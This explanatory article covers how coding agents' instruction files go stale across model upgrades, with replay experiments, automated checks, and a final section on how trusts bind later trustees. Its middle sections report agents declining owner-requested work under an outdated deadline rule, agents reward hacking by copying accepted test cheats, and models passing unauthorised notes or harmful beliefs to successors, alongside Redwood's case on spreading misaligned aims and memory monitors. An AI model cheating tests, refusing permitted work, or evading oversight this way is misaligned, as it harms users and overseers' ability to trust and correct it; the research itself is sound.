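The model given reasons cut 17.1% of the instructions, compared with 6.0% for the model without them. Its version did better than the other pruned version and the projects' own short rewrite, but it beat the original file by only 2.1 points. Agents also followed the rewrite's instructions more often when given the long original than when given the rewrite itself, which is odd if length makes agents disobey. The choice of tasks may explain part of this, because Chakrabarti included only tasks on which an agent with the original file had already succeeded at least once.

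Claude Code users can keep such reasons in HTML comments in CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's documentation explains that the harness strips these comments before loading the file, provided each stands as a block of its own. In Chakrabarti's trials, hiding the reasons from the model doing the work was better. When that model could read them too, lists ended up 28.5% too long, with no gain in requirements met. An agent that opens CLAUDE.md to edit it does see the comments, so a reason stored this way takes up no context in ordinary sessions but is available when a person or agent is deciding whether to delete the line.

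## What old rules do when a newer model reads them

A rule can become unnecessary even if nobody edits the project. Suppose a team adds "Be concise" to its instruction file because its agent writes long explanations, then switches to a newer model. The new model may never have had that problem, but Git has no change to record. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models, and advises developers who move to it to revisit instructions like "be concise". A leftover instruction may only take up space, or it may make short answers too short.

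According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed the help. The guide warns that these steps can narrow a newer model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* directs developers to a separate guide for each current model.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company also cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted text may still have mattered for work those evaluations don't cover.

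In one earlier case, Anthropic could name the failure that had disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the harness restart it with an empty context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and Anthropic writes that the resets "had become dead weight." Other parts of a harness can remain useful when the model improves. When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic stopped dividing work into one-feature stages in a harness that builds whole applications, but it kept the agent that plans the work, and a separate testing agent still helped on the hardest parts.

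### Rules about habits and rules about the project

Many instructions don't address a model's weaknesses. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied rules that maintainers had added to real skill files. Each rule named a command, path or identifier. For each one, they wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it, then compared answers given with the old and new versions of the skill. A program checked whether each answer used the right command or path.

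Across 16 open-weight models released between December 2023 and February 2026, the new version of the skill raised the share of compliant answers by an average of 41 percentage points. Older and newer models in the same family gained about equally, and the data make a difference of more than eight points unlikely. One rule told agents to read a file called knowledge/projects/_index.md, a name that a more capable model is no better at guessing. None of 80 answers mentioned the file with the old version, while 43 of 80 did with the new one. Four agents that could explore the repository themselves still took the required action 16 to 36 points more often with the new version.

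The rule "Be concise" corrects a model's habit, so it can become unnecessary when a newer model doesn't have that habit. A line that names the index file stays useful until the file moves, because it supplies a fact about the project.

### Six weeks of failures in one repository

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed both kinds of rule through six weeks of daily use. Three AI agent tools edited the researcher's own repository every day under a shared set of rules. The repository held text documents and small scripts for a job search, language study and administrative deadlines. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly happen again, the researcher recorded the failure and its fix.

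The record lists 118 failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 of them with a written rule, to 38 with code such as a hook or a commit check, and to the other 57 only by correcting the affected document. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes and didn't recur for at least a week after only 8. For the remaining 71, either less than a week had passed or the records didn't show whether the failure had recurred.

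Stale documentation was the largest class, with 48 failures, followed by wrong facts stated by an agent, with 20. However, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found 35 of the 48 on a single day, while running two audits of the whole repository. Without that day, stale documentation would have 13 failures and rank below wrong facts, so its first place depends on how thoroughly the repository was searched. There is better evidence that stale documentation keeps returning. All 13 of the earlier cases recurred, and after each new check against one form of staleness, a different form appeared within one to nine days.

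The repository also had a monthly audit, in which a model compares the documentation with the files and their history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested it on 47 statements known to be stale. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them on average, and three audits together found 64%. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct, but nine runs across three models all missed the same 12 statements. The 50% average may be too high, because an earlier audit by a model had found 22 of the 47.

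The audits did better on 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted. Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of them. The audits caught every schedule that contradicted another file, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures to find out whether old fixes still mattered. Each replay used two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy.

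| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with it | Did the replay test the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding a skill | Commit check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes, and the check was needed |
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes, and the rule made no difference |
| Using an em dash in a cover letter | Commit check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, because a written ban was in both copies |
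| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git reset | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, because no run tried the command |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined | No |

In three of the four scenarios that the agent completed, the failure did not recur when its fix was removed. But only the reversed-decision scenario tested whether a written rule was still needed. With the rule removed, the agent still read the newest log entry first. The em dash scenario did not test this, because another safeguard against the same mistake remained in force.

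In the reset scenario, the agent saved the unsaved work and repaired the repository safely with or without the hook. That is mildly encouraging, but the hook is meant for rare failures, and three runs are too few to find one. Even a failure that happens half the time would not appear in three runs one time in eight.

The model's age may not be the reason the failures didn't recur, either. The original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Google's Antigravity tool, whereas the main replay used Sonnet, and a reconstructed request may have lacked whatever triggered the original mistake. The best comparison across generations is how many letters contained an em dash. Two older Sonnet models together used one in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together used none in 12. If the model generation made no difference, two letters with em dashes would both come from the older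 models about a quarter of the time.

### A deadline rule meets a different date

The fifth scenario failed as a test because another old rule led the agent to decline the task. One of the repository's skills told agents to stop and ask before non-essential work on tools when a deadline in DEADLINES.md was close. The replay copies contained an earlier version of that file, but the agent took the current date from the computer's clock, which read 19 October 2026, so the old deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 loaded the skill and declined the task in all six runs. The replays had no chat window, so nobody could tell it to go ahead.

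The rule's wording had not changed, and the agent applied it sensibly to the dates it had. But the rule was meant to protect the owner's time, and here it blocked work the owner had asked for. It also caused the agent to decline one of the runs about skill totals, so the table has only two runs with that fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that future replays use a simulated clock.

The same rule had different effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 5 declined the time-estimate task in all six runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in three of six, but the older Sonnet 4.5 never declined it. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its successors is too large to attribute to chance, although it comes from one rule and one task. After an upgrade, the new model can therefore follow a rule that the previous one ignored. If that rule is badly worded or out of date, its owner may discover the problem only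 then.

### When removing a rule makes no difference

Sonnet 4.5 attempted the time-estimate task, so its runs did test the rule about estimates, which gave one to five minutes as the normal range. The rule didn't work: the model's estimate was at least twice the actual time in two of three runs with the rule and in two of three without it. Removing the rule about the reversed decision also made no difference, but that was because it had become unnecessary.

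Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, studied this ambiguity in 1,251 agent skills. They gave agents a task based on each skill, with and without the skill's text, and scored the results from 0 to 1. A common approach is to retire a skill if the difference between the two scores is close to zero. But the difference is zero both when the model scores 1 each time, and so can manage without the text, and when it scores 0 each time, and so the text needs repair. For each of four models, retiring every skill with a difference below 0.10 removed more than half of the skills that needed repair.

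One recommendation is to retire a skill only if the score without it is at least 0.8 and at least one other model does noticeably better with the skill than without it. The second condition is there because a high score may only mean that the task was too easy to need the skill. Nearly half of the high scores failed that condition.

To test whether retiring skills hurts performance, the researchers applied their method to a separate benchmark and deleted 18 skills. The agent's average score did not detectably change. Deleting all the skills lowered it by 19 points, so the benchmark was sensitive to the loss of text the agent still needed.

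The study also suggests that a small number of test runs is better spread across different tasks than repeated on one. Running three different tasks once each misclassified 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays used the second design.

### Written rules and automatic checks

Outdated totals in the documentation were the only failure that clearly came back without its fix. In all three runs without the check, Sonnet 5.5 added the new skill but left an old total somewhere. With the check in place, the agent made the same kind of mistake, but the check rejected the commit and printed the faulty lines and the correct number, and the agent then fixed them. Three failures in three runs without the check, against none in two runs with it, would arise by chance one time in ten, so the result is suggestive at best. The check works the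 same way whichever model wrote the text, though, because it counts the skills on disk each time and compares that number with the total in the text.

A check, unlike a written rule, works even if the model disregards the instruction file. The agent only needs to respond to an error message, which coding agents do all the time.

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tested this approach on a larger scale with a tool that turns an instruction file into checks. The tool handles rules in different ways:

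- For a banned command, it puts a small program in front of the real one and refuses to run it.
- For a rule about code style, it searches the code for the forbidden pattern.
- For a rule about which parts of a program may depend on which, it maps the dependencies.
- For a rule that requires judgement, it asks a model, and issues only a warning.

Sharma ran GPT-5.2 on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. With only an instruction file, 67.0% of the agent's final changes broke none of the rules that a tool could check. When the agent also received the results of the checks and had up to five rounds to correct its work, the share rose to 88.3%. When a second model reviewed the work in place of the checks, the share was 50.3%.

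The comparison favours the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to give the agent feedback and to measure its compliance. Some of the checks also misread the rules. People who examined 384 of the violations the tool had flagged in existing code judged 83% to be genuine. The agent still fixed more bugs with the checks (57.3%) than without them (53.0%), a measure that didn't depend on the checks. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them.

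Some of the false alarms come from a deliberate choice to have Sharma's tool apply the strictest reading of any unclear rule. For example, "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) makes it block three alternatives everywhere, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that this pushes maintainers to write clearer rules. That is fair if someone is there to fix the rule, but an agent working alone overnight would be stuck.

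*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) leaves less to interpretation by having people write each check in a small formal language. A rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money (the event) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the user is asked first (the response). The hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs, though the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same risks that were in the test. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side channels, security flaws that leak secrets through signs such as timing. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action, but the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When a language model wrote the household rules instead, they caught 71% of the hazards.

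Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own checks had similar problems. The hook against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted one of those commands. It also looked for "reset --hard" directly after "git", so it missed versions with another option in between. A new model may type the same command differently and get past a check like this. Checks on the finished result, such as the count of skills, are less vulnerable to such changes.

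Checks can also become outdated. One household rule in *AgentSpec* lets an agent pour water only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, so someone has to keep the list up to date. The skill check avoids this problem because it recalculates the correct number each time.

The more basic limit is that many rules have no test that a program can run. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that sorts users' corrections by how they can be tested. It writes a check if a program can test the correction directly, uses a model if testing takes interpretation, and leaves the rule inactive if the meaning stays unclear. One user's correction was to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. A program can detect that a comment has disappeared, but deciding whether it explained a workaround takes judgement. A check that relies on a model's judgement can change when the model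 does, which is the problem checks were meant to avoid.

### Recording the model and testing again

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes labeling each rule with the model that prompted it and a retest date. At every upgrade, the harness would rerun the task that originally failed, with the rule removed, and archive written rules that no longer change the outcome. Maintainers rarely keep the records this requires. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang and colleagues found that only 0.4% of nearly 7,000 commits revising skills had a model version in the subject line.

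Agents are unlikely to notice obsolete rules without such a test. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) had agents keep a list of rules about how a changing business system behaved. After one rule stopped applying, three models all made edits that should have triggered it. Nothing happened, but none of them removed the rule. The agents had something to explain when an unexpected result appeared, but when an expected result was missing, they saw only an empty field and nothing prompted them to compare it with their prediction. An instruction that has become unnecessary is even harder to spot, because the work goes well.

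The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total. At that price, running three replays for every line of a 39-line file would cost about $14, though long coding tasks would cost more. Saving a task that reliably triggers each failure is harder than paying for the replays.

Anthropic's experience supports testing gradually. When an engineer there cut a harness back drastically, its performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the team switched to removing one component at a time.

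Retesting is harder when people use different models on the same project. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues found that two models differed on whether to keep or retire 14% to 23% of skills, depending on the pair, and that differences in the models' general strength explained almost none of this. Between 19% and 32% of the skills that a method would retire for one model clearly helped another. Anthropic can send a shorter system prompt to its newest models and keep the longer one for the rest, but a shared AGENTS.md goes to whichever agent each contributor runs, so a line that one person's model no longer needs may still help someone else's.

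## When agents write the text that later agents read

An agent may have written that shared line. Claude Code and Codex can both draft a project's instruction file, though these drafts seem to help mainly when the project has little other documentation. Agents also save plans, keep notes for later sessions and write commit messages.

Commits are the easiest of these to count because some agents sign them. Galster and colleagues found 148,519 commits that credited an AI tool, in 3,392 of the 4,738 projects with agent configuration. The monthly number rose from near zero in early 2025 to more than 40,000 in March 2026. Including commits that agents wrote but didn't sign would raise these figures.

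The authorship of instruction files is harder to establish. Galster and colleagues recorded which of the files' commits had an AI co-author, but they did not determine how much of a typical CLAUDE.md agents wrote. Abubakar and colleagues found that 27 of the 85 saved plans had commits naming Claude or Cursor as co-author. These credits don't establish who wrote the plans, because a developer can commit an agent's draft without crediting the agent, and an agent can help commit a plan that a developer wrote.

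### Commit messages addressed to the next agent

When an agent finishes a change, its context usually includes the alternatives it rejected and the constraints it worked under. The commit records only the resulting code and, usually, a one-line summary. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes that agents also record the rejected alternatives and constraints in Git trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the commit message.

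Stetsenko's example is a program that loses its connection when a login token expires during a long operation. The first line of the message gives the purpose of the change, "Prevent silent session drops during long-running operations", and a short paragraph explains the fix. The trailers then record, among other things:

- **Constraint:** the login service has no way to check whether a token is still valid.
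- **Rejected:** tokens that last 24 hours, because they violate security policy, and refreshing on a timer, because of a timing bug.
- **Directive:** the error handling is broad on purpose, so don't narrow it without checking how the login service behaves.
- **Not-tested:** what happens when the login service starts slowly.

A later agent would use these records in five steps:

1. It notices a Lore configuration file, or trailers in the project's history, and reads the help text of the Lore command-line tool.
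2. Before editing a file, it runs a command that loads the recorded decisions about that file into its context.
3. It avoids the rejected alternatives and takes account of the directives.
4. It can run another command that lists constraints that may be out of date.
5. It writes its own commit message in the same format.

Nobody has tested whether this helps. Stetsenko suggests a trial in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one without. He also concedes that agents may write poor records that people approve without reading. The nearest evidence in Lore's favour is Chakrabarti's experiment, where structured notes about failed guesses kept lists of instructions short.

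Stetsenko also argues that a Lore record can't become outdated as the code changes, because Git stores the message and the change as one unalterable object. That is true of the message's description of the change, but a constraint describes conditions outside the commit. If the login service later adds a way to check tokens, the old message that none exists will be false. A maintainer can correct a false line in AGENTS.md, but correcting an old commit message means rewriting the project's history, which teams try hard to avoid. Lore text would therefore be harder to remove than an instruction file, but it would reach fewer agents, since an agent has to look for it.

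### Notes that nobody has corrected

When agents write what later agents read, a mistake can outlast the session that produced it without any change to the model. Suppose an agent notes that a project's tests need a particular database, and the team then replaces the database. The next agent may rely on the old note and repeat it in its own. Habits can persist the same way, as the name prefixes did when agents copied them into new functions.

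*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model notices that a stored memory is out of date. It has 400 scenarios about personal assistants. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for help recovering from a broken leg. The second message never mentions cycling, but it makes the earlier memory unsafe to rely on. The researchers placed each pair of messages within up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation and then asked about it in three ways. The table shows how often each system took the change into account.

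| Type of question | Example | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old memory | Does the user still cycle to work? | 22.0% | 80.5% | 90.0% |
| Assumes the old memory is true | Since the user cycles daily, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 2.0% | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Mentions neither fact | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 23.0% | 63.0% | 37.5% |
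| All questions | | 15.7% | 55.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the ordinary models. It usually recognised an outdated memory when asked about it, but it usually followed requests that assumed the memory was still correct. Developers often make such requests, such as asking an agent to add a test to a folder that no longer holds the tests.

Separate memory software didn't reliably fix the problem. One system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for about three quarters of the questions in the first two rows. But of the conflicting old entries it recalled when that information first arrived, it marked only 3.3% as needing an update, so both the old and new versions stayed in memory. CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, decides whether old entries are still valid when it stores new ones. This raised the score of the small model it runs on from 8.7% to 68.0%, although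 it still did poorly on questions that mentioned neither fact.

These scores may understate the models' abilities. Some of the expected conclusions are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to infer that the user has moved, though the user could be travelling. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Unlike these assistants, a coding agent can check many of its notes against the code, but it may not do so, given how faithfully agents followed stale instruction files.

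### A cheat in the shared record

An agent can also pick up bad behavior from work that another agent left behind. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with each design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code that treated test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it treated test inputs specially to make the faulty test pass.

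Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Besides the cheat in the file, some of the cheating came from the team instructions. They explained that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they could see no teammate's work. In a later experiment with the same model, 44% of agents cheated when the file held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. In that comparison, the example roughly doubled the rate, which is a large effect but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

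Agents seem to have learned from the file both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but the rate was still high. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Models also differed a good deal. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs with a cheat in view.

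The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose shared file was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. But written notes passed on little of the habit. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that could well be chance with 168 agents in each group.

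Repositories store code as well as notes. If an agent's cheat passes the tests and someone merges it, it stays in the repository, where every later agent can read it. This makes it more like Vaid's shared file than the handover notes. How far the cheat would spread is uncertain. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but Vaid ran the networks on two problems, and no agent cheated on the second.

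Warnings helped if they came early and through chat. A chat message from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. Once the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, an honest agent's note inside the file made almost no difference, which suggests that a comment in the code may not stop agents from copying what is near it.

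### Whether unwanted aims could spread the same way

Mistakes and cheats are limited problems compared with the one in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Redwood, an organisation that studies AI safety, argues that an AI could be well behaved at release and later acquire dangerous aims from its own accumulated notes. The argument has five steps:

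1. Developers will give agents memory that lasts across tasks, because it is useful. It might be a special store, or simply a codebase that many agents read and write.
2. A model that behaves well almost everywhere may still form an unwanted goal in a few situations.
3. If that goal concerns the long-term future, the agent that has it has a reason to pass it on to later agents through memory. An agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason.
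4. Some later agents will read those notes and adopt the goal, so a rare tendency becomes common.
5. Tests before release will miss the problem, because it appears only after a long chain of notes that testers can't afford to recreate.

The fourth step has some experimental support. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project, each with a memory file. They gave one agent a belief and the aim of spreading it, using wording that another model had refined over many rounds. An agent counted as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up a passion for whale conservation but not the belief that AI should dominate people. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents took up both beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents did not take up the second. In another setting, the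 researchers wiped each agent's context between meetings, and beliefs survived through the files the agents had written. A brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all the spread.

Those beliefs came from the researchers, so the experiment can't show whether agents would form such aims and pass them on unprompted, as the second and third steps require. Redwood called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example. Agents have since written to their successors without being set up to do so. Reuters reported in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had left notes apparently meant for later versions of itself, according to NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self*. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that OpenAI also found models in training that put unauthorised instructions into summaries a later context could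 inherit. In British government tests, separate runs left instructions in a public GitHub repository that later agents used, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*. These reports make it more plausible that agents will write such notes, but they don't show a long-term aim building up from one agent to the next.

A commenter on Redwood's post disagreed with the argument and thought training a more likely source of dangerous aims than memory, because training selects among behaviours much more intensely than text notes do. If training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, the commenter argued, notes probably won't either, and the first faults to spread should be those that training already produces, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests. Vaid's results fit that prediction. The reply was that an agent at work has more reason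 to think ahead than one in training, because its project continues and later copies of it will affect the outcome. The commenter accepted that models might reason this way but still expected notes to influence them less than training does.

The commenter also doubted that notes with delayed benefits would prevail, because a note that brings a benefit only after six months goes through far fewer rounds of selection than one that spreads quickly. Another participant countered that a company may run many copies of a model with separate memories, which raises the chance that at least one goes wrong and then influences the others.

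A third objection was that the model's parameters stay fixed while the notes change, so a note has to overcome the model's training to behave well. The commenter thought that even a deliberate search would find no text that turned current models into schemers, meaning models that pursue hidden aims. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a deliberate search and found harmful beliefs that some models adopted and stronger ones resisted. But those agents advocated their beliefs openly in a file that anyone could read, which is far from scheming.

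Redwood's proposed safeguards include keeping memory readable, resetting it from time to time, and using a copy of the model that cannot access the memory to monitor the other copies. Repository text already allows the first two, since people can read it and Git can restore an earlier version. The third is harder for software. Redwood acknowledges that a monitor without the memory may lack the context to recognise a bad action, and when the memory is the codebase, the monitor can hardly judge a change without reading it.

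## How a trust binds people who come later

A trustee has a legal duty to follow the terms of a trust because someone else can take the trustee to court, but nobody has a legal duty to follow a note in a repository.

### The parts of a trust

Suppose a woman's will leaves $300,000 to a bank, which must invest it for her daughter and give it to her when she turns 30. The mother is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the daughter is the beneficiary.

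A trust needs property, so after the mother's death, her executors transfer the money to the bank, which becomes its legal owner. The bank may decline the job, but once it accepts, it holds the money on the terms in the will.

A trust instrument is the document that states a trust's terms. The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000), a model law for American states, requires a trust's purposes to be lawful, achievable and consistent with public policy, and its terms to be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. A trust's force doesn't come from the writing itself, since the Code accepts an oral trust if there is clear and convincing evidence of it and no other statute requires a document.

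As legal owner, the bank can buy and sell investments in its own name, but it owes duties to the daughter. It must be loyal to her interests, invest prudently, keep records and tell her how it is managing the money. Under the Code, one person can't be both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary, since that person would owe duties to nobody else.

If the bank neglects its duties, the daughter can sue. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 1001* lists what a court can do for her. It can order the trustee to perform its duties, forbid a breach that hasn't happened yet, or make the trustee repay a loss. It can cut the trustee's pay, suspend the trustee or remove it. In some cases it can recover property that the trustee wrongly gave away. Under *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 706*, the settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary can ask the court to remove a trustee, and the court can act on its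 own initiative. A new trustee takes over the property on the same terms.

The mother can't do any of this after her death. Her words still bind the bank only because a living person has standing (the right to bring the matter to court) and the court will act. If the bank ignores a term and nobody with standing objects, the term has no practical effect.

### Trusts with nobody to enforce them

Private trusts for a purpose generally fail because they have no beneficiary who could sue. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court explained that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." An English court later refused to uphold a trust to maintain good relations between nations and preserve the independence of newspapers. Even if someone could have enforced the trust, a court would have struggled to tell whether the trustees had followed its terms.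 Courts also reject purposes they consider useless or capricious, such as blocking up the doors and windows of a house for 20 years, which one English will required.

Judges made a few exceptions, mainly for the care of graves and animals. American lawyers call these honorary trusts, because trustees could carry out the settlor's wishes but nobody could make them do so. The *Uniform Trust Code* makes these trusts enforceable by letting the settlor name someone to enforce them, or a court appoint someone if the settlor didn't. Under the code, a trust for a pet lasts for the animal's life, and most other private purpose trusts last up to 21 years, though each state can change that limit. Bermuda allows purpose trusts that last forever.

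Charitable trusts don't need a particular beneficiary, because the attorney general can enforce them on the public's behalf. A charitable purpose must benefit the community, for example by relieving poverty or advancing education, religion or health. A scholarship fund can therefore outlast everyone who knew its founder and still have someone with the power to enforce it. But an attorney general may not notice a breach or choose to pursue it. The Code also lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue, but that helps only while the settlor is alive.

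### Ending a trust early

The daughter's right to sue protects her from the bank, but it is less obvious why she should have to obey the terms too if she wants the money at 22. English and American courts disagree on this.

The English answer comes from *Saunders v. Vautier*, which the High Court of Chancery decided in 1841. Richard Wright's will had left £2,000 of East India Company stock in trust for a great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier. The trustees were to reinvest the dividends until Vautier was 25 and then transfer everything to him. When Vautier turned 21, then the age of adulthood, he asked to receive the stock immediately because he was about to marry and wanted to start a business. Other relatives argued that he owned nothing until he reached 25.

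The judge, Lord Cottenham, disagreed. The will separated the stock from the rest of the estate immediately and named nobody else to receive it if Vautier died young. Vautier's interest had therefore vested, meaning it already belonged to him unconditionally. Only the payment was delayed, and the court ordered the transfer at 21.

*The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) describes how later courts applied the principle more widely. Beneficiaries can end a trust, whatever its terms, if they are all adults of sound mind, together own the whole benefit of the trust, and all agree. A settlor can't simply forbid this. One will required trustees to buy annuities (regular incomes) for several people and banned those people from taking cash instead, but in 1860 a court let them take the cash. In 1896 the owners of an estate received £5,000 that a will had set aside for planting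 trees on it.

Courts usually justify the rule by saying that beneficiaries own the property and can do as they like with it. Another justification is that making them wait would be futile. Vautier could have sold his right to the stock at 21, though for less than the stock was worth, so the delay would only have cost him money. Neither explanation covers the case of the estate, whose owners had a right to have trees planted rather than a right to £5,000. In 1895 the House of Lords said that earlier judges had "rather assumed than decided" the point, but thought the rule too well established to question.

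The American answer comes from *Claflin v. Claflin*, an 1889 decision of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Wilbur Claflin's will left a third of what remained of his personal estate in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment, then sued for the rest before he turned 25. The court agreed that his interest had vested and that nobody else had a claim to the money. It recognised that English judges would have ordered the money paid to him, but it refused to do so.

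The court reasoned that the father had foreseen exactly this situation and had the right to attach conditions to a gift as long as they didn't break the law or go against public policy. The delay also served a purpose, because Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while the trustees held it.

American law has since turned this reasoning into a test of whether the trust still serves a "material purpose". Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 411*, the beneficiaries can end a private trust if they all agree and no such purpose requires it to continue. If the settlor is alive and joins them, a court may end the trust even if a material purpose remains. The terms become harder to escape once the settlor dies, because nobody else can give that consent.

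Before a reason for a trust counts, the *Uniform Trust Code*'s official comments call for evidence of a particular concern, such as doubt about a beneficiary's maturity or skill with money. The table applies both rules to the daughter at 22, assuming her mother chose the age of 30 to stop her from spending the money too young.

| Circumstances | English rule | American rule |
|---|---|---|
| The mother is dead and nobody else has an interest | The daughter can take the $300,000 now | The daughter must wait until 30 |
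| The mother created the trust while alive and now agrees to end it | The daughter can take the money, and didn't need her mother's agreement | A court may end the trust |
| The mother is dead, and the money goes to an adult cousin if the daughter dies before 30 | The daughter can take the money only if the cousin agrees | The daughter must wait, even if the cousin agrees |

An English settlor can therefore make a trust harder to end by giving other people a stake in it. If those people are children or haven't been born yet, a court has to decide whether to consent for them.

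The American rule protects a beneficiary less than it seems to. Adelbert could still have sold his interest, and his creditors could have taken it. The court left open whether a buyer would also have had to wait. If so, Adelbert could have sold only at a discount, which would have left him with less money but still free to spend it. American settlors often add a spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary from selling the interest and most creditors from seizing it.

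Both rules also depend on the trustee following them. Adelbert had to sue because the trustees had not paid him early. If they had, probably no one would have complained.

### Planning for what the settlor can't foresee

A fixed payout age serves the daughter badly if she falls seriously ill at 23. Courts can sometimes change a trust's terms when circumstances change, but a settlor can also leave decisions to people who will know more at the time.

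The simplest way is to give the trustee discretion over when to pay, how much or to whom. Settlors often add a letter of wishes saying how they hope the trustee will use it. The trustee should consider the letter but doesn't have to follow it. The letter can still matter a good deal. Wilde imagines one that makes it clear the trustees will give everything to a particular person at 21. Others who might have received something may then agree to an early payment to that person for little or nothing in return, since they expect nothing if they wait.

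Discretion also makes it less clear who can end a trust. In England, everyone who might benefit from a discretionary trust can together claim the property. But if the trustee can add new beneficiaries, there may be no complete list of everyone who must agree. Appleby's *The Saunders v Vautier principle* reports that an English judge thought such a power would prevent early termination unless the trustee gave it up, though the outcome of the case didn't depend on this view. Guernsey's Court of Appeal, by contrast, held in 2019 that beneficiaries could end a discretionary trust there.

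An instrument can also let someone amend its terms or change its beneficiaries. *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), decided by the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda and several other jurisdictions, shows that even a very broad power has limits. Two Taiwanese brothers had set up a Bermuda trust for their descendants in 2001. The trustee could add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons". In 2005 the trustee decided to exclude the entire family and move the assets to a separate purpose trust.

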